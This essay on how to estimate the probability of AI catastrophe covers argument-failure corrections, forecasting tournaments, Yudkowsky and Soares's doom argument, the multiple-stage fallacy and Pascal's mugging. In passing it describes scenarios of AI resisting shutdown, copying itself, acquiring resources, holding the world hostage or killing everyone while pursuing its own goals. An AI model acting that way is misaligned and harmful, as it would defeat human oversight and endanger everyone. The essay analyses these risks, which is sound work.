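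Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions, and people's short-range accuracy did not correlate with their views of long-range risk. The same results therefore don't support dismissing the superforecasters' risk figure as worthless.

The poor record on AI progress matters more narrowly, because the low figure depended partly on expecting slow progress. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can replace human labour, arrived by 2070. Their unconditional figure was 0.225 per cent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters now give AGI an 80 per cent chance before 2100 and, if it comes, a median date of 2047. That implies about a 40 per cent chance by 2047.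 If the conditional 1 per cent still holds, AGI by 2047 contributes about 0.4 per cent to the risk of extinction by 2100, more than the entire earlier figure. The two surveys define AGI differently, and multiplying medians gives only a rough result, but a superforecaster who gave 0.2 per cent in 2022 probably ought to give more now.

### Correcting a low figure, and the forecasters' reply

If the reasoning behind the 0.38 per cent estimate has a 20 per cent chance of failing, and the risk is 10 per cent if it does, the formula gives an overall probability of 0.8 × 0.38% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 2.3 per cent. That is about six times the original estimate, and 2 percentage points of it come from the possibility that the reasoning fails.

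A superforecaster can reasonably reply that the 0.38 per cent figure, unlike the physicist's internal probability of one in a billion, is supposed to be an overall judgment that already includes the chance of being wrong. Correcting it again would count the same doubt twice.

Some evidence suggests that forecasters think this way. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, tried to list everything that could plausibly lead to catastrophe, then included "Probably not thinking of some stuff" among the most likely sources of catastrophe. The sceptics Rosenberg and colleagues studied started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Their low figure was more like a prior they had not given up than the conclusion of an argument.

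The reply is right about the arithmetic, but anyone who makes it can still check their own number. If 0.38 per cent already includes a 20 per cent chance that the reasoning fails, the risk if it does fail can be at most 1.9 per cent, because 20 per cent of 1.9 per cent is 0.38 per cent. If the chance of failure is 5 per cent, that risk can be as high as 7.6 per cent. So a superforecaster who gives a figure of 0.38 per cent has to be rather sure of the slow-change picture, or think that AI would be fairly safe even if that picture were wrong.

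Many of them seem to think the second. Sceptics in the 2023 study gave a 1 per cent chance that an evaluator would find by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would have raised their median estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1 per cent to only 1 per cent. If we use 1 per cent instead of 10 per cent as the risk when the argument fails, the worked example gives about 0.5 per cent instead of 2.3 per cent.

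That position is coherent, but it requires the sceptic to believe that people like those in the concerned group, who said 20 per cent, would be far too worried even if the sceptic had already turned out to be wrong about something important. Given the tournament's record on AI progress, that belief looks too confident.

### The near-certain argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the other extreme in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that current training methods shape an AI's behavior but don't let its makers control which goals it ends up with. In their view, those goals will almost certainly differ from ours, and a superintelligent AI that pursued them would kill everyone as a side effect. Engineers can test their safety methods only on AIs too weak to kill us, but the methods have to work the first time they are used on an AI strong enough to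 do so.

The claim applies only if someone builds superintelligence by something like modern methods, and it includes no numerical probability. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 99 per cent if the argument holds and 10 per cent if it fails. With a 30 per cent chance that it fails, the overall probability is 0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 10%, or about 72 per cent.

There are certainly places where it might fail. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that Yudkowsky and Soares lean on an analogy with evolution, which could shape human motives only through the genome, whereas training adjusts every parameter of an AI directly. They also deny that there will be a sharp line between AIs too weak to be dangerous and AIs too strong to stop. In between, they expect people to notice problems and fix them, as people did with cars and planes. (Barnett and colleagues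 founded an AI company, Mechanize, and say their critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world.)

But the high figure remains worrying even with moderate doubt about the argument. If the risk were only 1 per cent once the argument failed, the 72 per cent would still fall no further than 70. Bringing the overall figure below 10 per cent requires giving the argument less than a one in ten chance of being sound. Barnett and colleagues may well be that confident that it is wrong, but merely finding the argument shaky doesn't justify an estimate near zero.

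### Doubting a list of stages

Many people get a low number for AI risk by splitting the catastrophe into stages. The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog did this in a review of the book, with five ways in which humanity might escape:

- There is a 10 per cent chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents.
- If somebody does, there is a 70 per cent chance that ordinary training makes them safe enough.
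- If it doesn't, there is a 70 per cent chance that better methods will.
- If those fail too, there is a 60 per cent chance that alarming near misses lead people to shut the AIs down in time.
- If even that fails, there is a 20 per cent chance that the AIs can't defeat humanity.

All five have to fail, so the risk is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6 per cent. Bentham's Bulldog thinks even that is an outrageous risk to run.

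Max Harms (2026), in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, calls this an instance of the multiple-stage fallacy, a name Yudkowsky coined about ten years ago. Harms researches AI alignment (how to make AIs want what we want) at the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work. The fallacy has three parts. People don't revise their beliefs enough after supposing that an earlier stage went badly. They forget that there may be several ways to reach the same outcome. They also tend to give each stage a moderate probability, so any event looks unlikely if it is split into enough stages.

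Harms illustrates how little a moderate-looking number can mean. To survive a century with superintelligence, we have to survive each year of it. A 99 per cent chance of surviving any single year sounds cautious, but over a hundred such years it gives a 63 per cent chance that everyone dies. In this case, splitting the century into years makes doom look likely.

Bentham's Bulldog anticipated the charge, saying that each probability already assumed the earlier safeguards had failed. People also often make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all. This is a fair defence of the method, but the numbers still look suspicious. If ordinary training has failed to make AIs safe, we have learnt that the problem is harder than we hoped, yet better methods have the same 70 per cent chance of success in this estimate. If we lower that to 40 per cent, and the chance of a timely shutdown from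 60 to 40 per cent, the total risk rises from 2.6 to about 7.8 per cent.

The list also leaves out some routes to catastrophe. Harms mentions people using an obedient AI to commit some horrific act, one rogue AI holding the world hostage while the rest behave, and a gradual loss of control to AIs that outcompete us. Bentham's Bulldog did consider misuse, and gave it a separate 8 per cent. That is about three times the 2.6 per cent for the five stages, so 2.6 per cent is not this blogger's total estimate of AI risk.

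Whether argument failure helps the optimist or the pessimist depends on which argument we doubt. Doubts about Yudkowsky and Soares's premises lower a figure of 99 per cent. Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6 per cent already includes those doubts, as the chances that training works, that better methods work, and so on, so subtracting for them again would count them twice. It does not include doubts about whether the list is complete or whether its stages are as independent as they look. Some of these doubts could lower the figure, because there may be safeguards that nobody listed, but it can fall by only 2.6 percentage points and can rise by far more. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the list is badly wrong, and the risk in that case is 20 per cent, the total is again about 7.8 per cent.

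Harms concedes that a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares has made a mistake, because one short book on a controversial subject shouldn't leave anyone extremely confident. Harms says their own pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions and not finding them. That experience may justify their confidence, but other people can't easily check it.

### Why doubt changes low figures more

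Suppose one person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent and another puts it at 99 per cent. Each then accepts a 20 per cent chance that their reasoning is worthless, and would put the risk at 50 per cent if it were. The low figure rises to 10.8 per cent and the high one falls to 89.2 per cent. Both move by 9.8 points, but the low figure is now almost eleven times as large, while the high one has shrunk by only about a tenth.

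The symmetry depends on both figures falling back to 50 per cent if the argument fails. If both would fall back to 10 per cent, the low figure rises by only 1.8 points, from 1 to 2.8 per cent, and the high one drops by 17.8 points, from 99 to 81.2 per cent. Even so, the optimist's figure nearly triples, while the pessimist remains extremely worried.

Giving even a little weight to opposing views can have this effect. Bentham's Bulldog imagines someone whose estimate is 1 per cent and who comes to think there is a 90 per cent chance that this is right, an 8 per cent chance that the true figure is zero, and a 2 per cent chance that it is 30 per cent. The average rises to 1.5 per cent, even though the person thinks zero is four times as likely as 30 per cent.

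### Are the numbers fit for policy?

Every result in these examples depends on guessed inputs, and changing one of them turned 2.3 per cent into 0.5. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, would say this is a problem with AI risk estimates in general, which they describe as speculation dressed up as measurement. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) summarises their view as being that forecasts of rare, unique or distant events should not guide policy unless the system in question is purely physical.

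Ezra Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, acknowledged in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that nobody knows how to elicit good forecasts of very unlikely events, so the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, thinks probabilities can still be useful for policy. One reason, according to Karger, is that the people who hold hearings on AI already assume the risk is or isn't big enough to matter, and a stated number lets others see that assumption and argue with it. Price adds that when we can't avoid a choice, and doing nothing is one of the options, rough judgments are all we have. Unreliable estimates also don't favour either side, because if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI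 are unnecessary or that they would do more good than harm.

Governments needn't rely on a single probability, and *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends other tools for handling the uncertainty. Some decisions may not need a precise figure. One of the sceptics in the 2023 study said that a 1 per cent chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance. When the 2022 tournament asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among threats to humanity's survival, the superforecasters gave the largest share to AI, even though they put the risk from it at 0.38 per cent.

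## Whether to act on the small probability that remains

After correcting an estimate for the chance that the argument is wrong, we still have to decide whether to act on the resulting probability. The usual rule is to maximise expected value, which makes many precautions look worth taking. But following that rule leads to very strange choices as the probabilities get smaller and the stakes get bigger.

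### The mugger's offer

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to kill 3^^^^3 people. In this arrow notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3^^^^3 is incomparably larger.

The stranger is almost certainly lying. But on a common formal version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis becomes less probable only as its shortest description gets longer, and 3^^^^3 has a very short description. Adding another arrow to the number makes the threat vastly worse but hardly any less probable, so the expected number of deaths from refusing has no limit. Yudkowsky would not have paid, but he could not satisfactorily explain why, and he worried about an AI that followed this calculation.

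*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue between Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun. The mugger offers to return tomorrow with ten times the contents of Pascal's wallet. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of that, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times. Pascal sensibly answers that the chance of getting so much money is far lower. The mugger then claims to have magic powers that can grant any finite amount of happy life. Pascal makes the mistake of putting the chance that the mugger can and will keep any such promise, however large, at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which is worth 100 days in expectation, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

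The chance that an argument is wrong seems to help the mugger, who reminds Pascal that "we are all fallible". Ord and colleagues said much the same about physicists. If Pascal can't rule out the magic, a big enough promise will always outweigh the low probability that the mugger can keep it.

But fallibility doesn't set a minimum probability for every claim. Suppose we refuse to go below one in a million for anything, and ten million muggers each claim to be the world's only real magician. The probabilities of their claims would add up to at least ten, but the total can't exceed one. Karnofsky (2014), who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes a similar complaint in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*. He objects that some people don't feel confident enough to go below 10⁻⁶, yet become certain of the very surprising conclusion that a donation which might save 10⁵⁰ lives must be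 worth 10⁴⁴.

The chance that an argument is wrong also counts against the mugger, whose story is an argument and probably an unsound one. If a collider's safety argument fails, there may be a real chance of disaster, so doubt can multiply a tiny risk by a thousand. Doubt about the mugger's story can only reduce the expected benefit of paying, because giving up the wallet achieves nothing if the story is false. But a fixed reduction isn't enough to justify refusing, because if Pascal decides that his probability should be a million times lower, the mugger can promise a million times as many days.

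Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, examined how Pascal should allow for his own mistakes. Suppose half of all muggers deserve a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ and half deserve 10⁻²⁰, and Pascal can't tell which are which. Whatever he guesses, he should use the average, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. If he guesses 10⁻¹⁶, he should therefore halve the value he sees in the offer. He should refuse an offer that seems to return 1.5 days for one, because it really returns 0.75. The original offer, which seemed to be worth 100 days, is still worth 50.

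The problem gets worse when Pascal guesses a probability of 10⁻²⁰. For the offer to appear worth 1.5 days, the mugger must now promise 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, which are worth about 7,500 days at the right probability. Pascal should therefore refuse the honest-looking mugger and pay the shifty-looking one. He could resist more tempting offers if he tended to overestimate tiny probabilities, but in Russell's models the discount is always finite, so he should still accept a large enough offer.

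### Dropping a pencil

Ord and colleagues argue that we don't have to avoid every action we can't prove safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but when there is no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the expected losses balance.

This is a good reply because a decision depends on the difference between the chance of disaster if we act and the chance if we don't. If both are 10⁻²⁰, the difference is zero, so the risk shouldn't affect the decision, however terrible the disaster would be.

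The chances stop cancelling when a reason applies to only one side. In some speculative theories a collider might make something dangerous, and nobody has an equally good theory in which leaving it off destroys the Earth. The mugger's threat is also a reason, though a weak one, because people who make threats are at least slightly more likely to carry them out against those who refuse. Yudkowsky pointed out that, unless the chances cancel exactly, an expected-value maximiser will act on whatever tiny difference remains. With 10⁴⁰ lives at stake, a difference of 10⁻³⁰ in probability amounts to ten billion expected lives.

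Colliders also differ from muggers in how the stakes are set. Bostrom's mugger asks for Pascal's probability first and then names a prize big enough to outweigh it, whereas the number of people on Earth doesn't depend on how probable we think a disaster is. The stakes of a real disaster can still become enormous if they include everyone who might ever live.

### GiveWell's adjustment

GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), also by Karnofsky, offers a way to refuse the mugger while still maximising expected value. It addressed donors who ranked charities by estimated good per dollar, however rough the estimates.

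If one restaurant averages five stars from 3 reviews and another averages 4.75 from 200, most people would trust the second more. A beer-rating site that Karnofsky cites accounts for the number of reviews by effectively giving every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. By the same rule, the first restaurant would score about 3.97 and the second about 4.70.

Karnofsky wanted to treat estimates of an action's value in the same way. The prior is a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on zero. The estimate has an error that follows a bell curve too. Combining them gives:

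adjusted value = estimate × prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the possible values are. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 2 with an error of 1 becomes 2 × 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 1. An estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 becomes 1,000 × 1 ÷ (1 + 1,000,000), or about 0.001, so the larger estimate ends up at about a thousandth of the smaller one.

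With a mugger, the error is about as large as the claim. A claim of X is then worth X ÷ (X² + 1), which falls as X rises above 1, so promising more makes the offer worse. Assuming a 99.99 per cent chance that the mugger is wrong would discount the claim far too little, because it would reduce a claim of a million to 100, while the formula reduces it to about a millionth.

Ord and Karnofsky argued about this in the comments. Karnofsky thought the collider paper used the method the post was attacking, since it assumed a 90 per cent chance of being wrong and still got a figure a hundred times the original. Ord agreed that estimates need adjusting towards a prior, but said that a normal or log-normal prior was the wrong one for muggers and colliders. (In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve.) Ord didn't explain why, but an obvious reason for colliders is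 that the planet either survives or doesn't, which a bell curve centred on zero describes poorly.

The conclusion here depends mostly on the prior being a bell curve. Kaas (2013), in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, an essay funded by Yudkowsky's institute, points out that a value ten standard deviations out is about 10²² times less likely than one at the centre. A commenter on *Maximizing Cost-Effectiveness via Critical Inquiry*, Karnofsky's follow-up post, says that such a prior would give successes like the eradication of smallpox a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so low that we would have to conclude the eradication was a hoax.

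A prior with heavier tails, meaning one that gives more probability to extreme values, shrinks large estimates much less. Kaas imagines a charity whose true value is 0, 1 or 100, with prior probabilities of 49.99, 50 and 0.01 per cent. An analysis gives the right answer half the time and otherwise gives one of the three values at random. If it gives 100, the charity's expected value is only about 0.54. If the prior probabilities are instead 49, 50 and 1 per cent, the same result implies an expected value of about 4.4.

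Karnofsky thinks it matters most whether the prior probability of doing at least X good falls faster than X rises. In one of Kaas's examples it does. The chance that a charity saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars is 1 in 1,000, and the chance that it saves at least 100,000 is one in a million. The second claim is a hundred times bigger and a thousand times less likely, so evidence ten times as strong would make up the difference. This prior could still defeat a mugger, because a promise a million times bigger would be a billion times less likely. It would also allow for smallpox eradication, which makes it much more believable than the bell curve.

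But we can't choose such a prior merely because it gives sensible advice. As Kaas says, a probability has to come from a model of the world. Perhaps Pascal should think that very few people can ever decide the fate of vast numbers of others, which would make bigger promises less credible. But if he is unsure of that reasoning, the mugger can appeal to the chance that it is wrong.

In 2014 Karnofsky said that the argument had never depended on thin tails. If an estimate is so vague that it tells us almost nothing, we should stay close to the prior, whatever the prior's shape. Karnofsky would pay a dollar for a reliable 10-in-N chance of saving N lives, even for an astronomical N, but not for a stranger's promise to save them. This matches most people's reaction to the mugger. However, the 2014 calculations use medians, because Karnofsky found that very heavy tails produced unrealistically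 high averages. The mugger relies on those averages, because expected value is an average, so the reply doesn't fully answer the problem.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

A simpler defence is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. Thorstad (2025) reports in *Epistemics (Part 10)* thresholds of about 10⁻⁵ from the Marquis de Condorcet, 10⁻⁶ from the mathematician Émile Borel and 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ from the philosopher Bradley Monton. Pascal would have kept his wallet under Monton's threshold, but if he had found the mugger ten times more believable, the probability would have exceeded it.

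Anyone who uses a threshold should correct for argument failure first. With a threshold of 10⁻⁸, they would ignore a reported risk of 10⁻⁹. But if the corrected figure is 10⁻⁶, as in the worked example from Ord and colleagues, the risk is a hundred times too large to ignore. Doing things in the wrong order amounts to treating the chance of a mistake as zero because the report didn't mention it. (Condorcet's threshold would dismiss even the corrected risk, which for 6.5 billion people means 6,500 expected deaths.)

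Whether we ignore a possibility also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. In a free lottery with a hundred million tickets, each of which wins a different valuable prize, a ticket has a 10⁻⁸ chance of winning any particular prize. If we ignore probabilities below 10⁻⁷, we conclude that the ticket is worthless, although it is certain to win something. We could group the prizes together, but then we need a rule for grouping. Petra Kosonen has studied several versions of discounting small probabilities and found problems of this kind, as well as cases where a discounter accepts a series of trades that together are certain to leave them worse off.

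Risks can be split in the same way. If 10,000 laboratories each run an independent 1 in a billion risk of destroying the world, their combined risk is about 1 in 100,000. Someone who ignores risks below 1 in 100 million and assesses each laboratory separately will ignore the entire combined risk.

Other philosophers accept the alternative, which they call fanaticism. On this view, for any sure good, some tiny chance of a large enough good is better. Hayden Wilkinson defends it largely by showing that rejecting it has odd consequences. The basic argument starts with a guaranteed prize, such as one extra year of happy life. If you could swap it for a 99 per cent chance of a prize a million times bigger, refusing would seem perverse. You could then make the same trade again, giving up 1 per cent of your remaining chance, which leaves 98.01 per cent, for a prize a million times bigger still.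 After 1,375 trades the chance of winning anything is below one in a million. If every trade was an improvement, the last gamble must be better than the guaranteed year.

Someone with Borel's threshold would accept the first 1,374 trades but refuse the next, however large the prize, because it would lower the chance from about 1.006 to 0.996 in a million. That is a strange place to stop, since this trade is no different in kind from the ones before it.

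Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue that every response has a drawback like this. We can be reckless and accept the final gamble. We can be timid and, at some point, turn down an arbitrarily large improvement to avoid slightly lower odds. Or we can deny that a series of improvements has to add up to an improvement. Bounded utility, which places an upper limit on how good an outcome can be, is a form of timidity. It defeats the mugger's argument because nothing he promises can be worth more than the limit, but near the limit another trillion happy lives count for almost nothing.

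The timid option looks the least bad for muggers, because everything we know about them supports refusing. But we still don't know where to set the threshold. Monton's and Condorcet's thresholds differ by a factor of 20 billion, and the collider example, at one in a million, falls between them.

### Is AI risk a mugging?

People often dismiss concern about AI as a Pascal's mugging. The essay *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* objects that people now use the phrase for any argument with a low probability and huge stakes. In the original thought experiment, the probability is so small that no ordinary decision would take account of it.

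Most experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe in whole percentage points, so Price rejected the comparison with Pascal's mugging. Even Karnofsky, whose GiveWell post argued against giving in to the mugger, doesn't treat the risk as tiny. In 80,000 Hours' July 2025 interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, by then at the AI company Anthropic, gave roughly even odds that things would go well even if humanity stayed reckless. Karnofsky had already denied in 2014 that the adjustment ruled out charities that try to prevent human extinction.

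But a donor or researcher also needs to know the chance that their own effort will prevent the catastrophe, which is much smaller. Thorstad quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who suggested that spending $1 billion carefully would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If the benefit is proportional to the money, a $1,000 donation has a 1 in 100 billion chance, which is far below Borel's threshold but far above Monton's.

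A small individual share isn't enough to make something a mugging. Kaas compares the work to political campaigns and medical research, where one person's contribution will probably change nothing but the combined effort might decide the result. If a million people each gave $1,000, together they would have the full 1 in 100,000 chance, and it would be absurd for all of them to give nothing because each share was negligible. Greaves and MacAskill note that we wear seat belts on a 500-mile drive, even though the risk of dying is about one in a million.

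We can do the sum without counting future generations. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion or so people alive, $1 billion spent on a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting it would save an expected 80,000 lives, at $12,500 each. In 2013 Kaas assumed that international aid saved a life for about $1,000. On these numbers, AI work costs about 12 times as much per life saved as aid, but better evidence could easily reverse that ranking. Greaves and MacAskill meant their 1 in 100,000 as a lower bound, and we can debate that figure without a theory of fanaticism.

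The chance that the argument is wrong weakens this case. If the reasoning behind the 1 in 100,000 has a 90 per cent chance of being worthless, and the money does nothing if it is, the figure falls to one in a million and the cost per life rises to $125,000. The work might also backfire, perhaps by helping somebody build dangerous systems sooner. If $1 billion has a 10-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe and a 9-in-a-million chance of causing one, it lowers the probability of catastrophe by only one in a million. Unlike in the pencil case, we know of ways the work could help and ways it could do harm, so we have to find out which are stronger.

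The comparison with a mugging is much fairer when the argument depends on astronomical numbers of future people. Thorstad quotes Bentham's Bulldog, who gives an estimate of 10⁵² future lives a 0.01 per cent chance of being right. Reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would then be worth 10²⁸ lives. In the dialogue *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub uses this kind of reasoning to ask Pascal's descendant for a pint, appealing to plausible facts about the long-term future rather than to magic.

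Thorstad was mainly criticising the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, who had argued that even a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high. They disagreed about the "time of perils" hypothesis, which says that the risk of extinction is high now but will soon fall and stay very low. Unless something like this is true, preventing one catastrophe gains much less, because another will probably follow. The versions that make prevention most valuable require the risk to fall by four or five orders of magnitude and stay that low for perhaps a million years or more. Thorstad objects that people can't just assign a 1 per cent probability to such a claim, since anyone can invent others, such as a future in which a dictator called Carol tortures everyone.

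Chappell replied that the 1 per cent was an illustration and that Carol is far less credible than the time of perils. Chappell's point about expected value was that calling a hypothesis "inconclusive" doesn't make its probability negligible. That is right, but Thorstad is also right that the 1 per cent needs evidence. Nor can the 1 per cent be used repeatedly. If an argument needs eight independent claims, each with a 1 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 10⁻¹⁶, which is the probability Pascal gave to the mugger.
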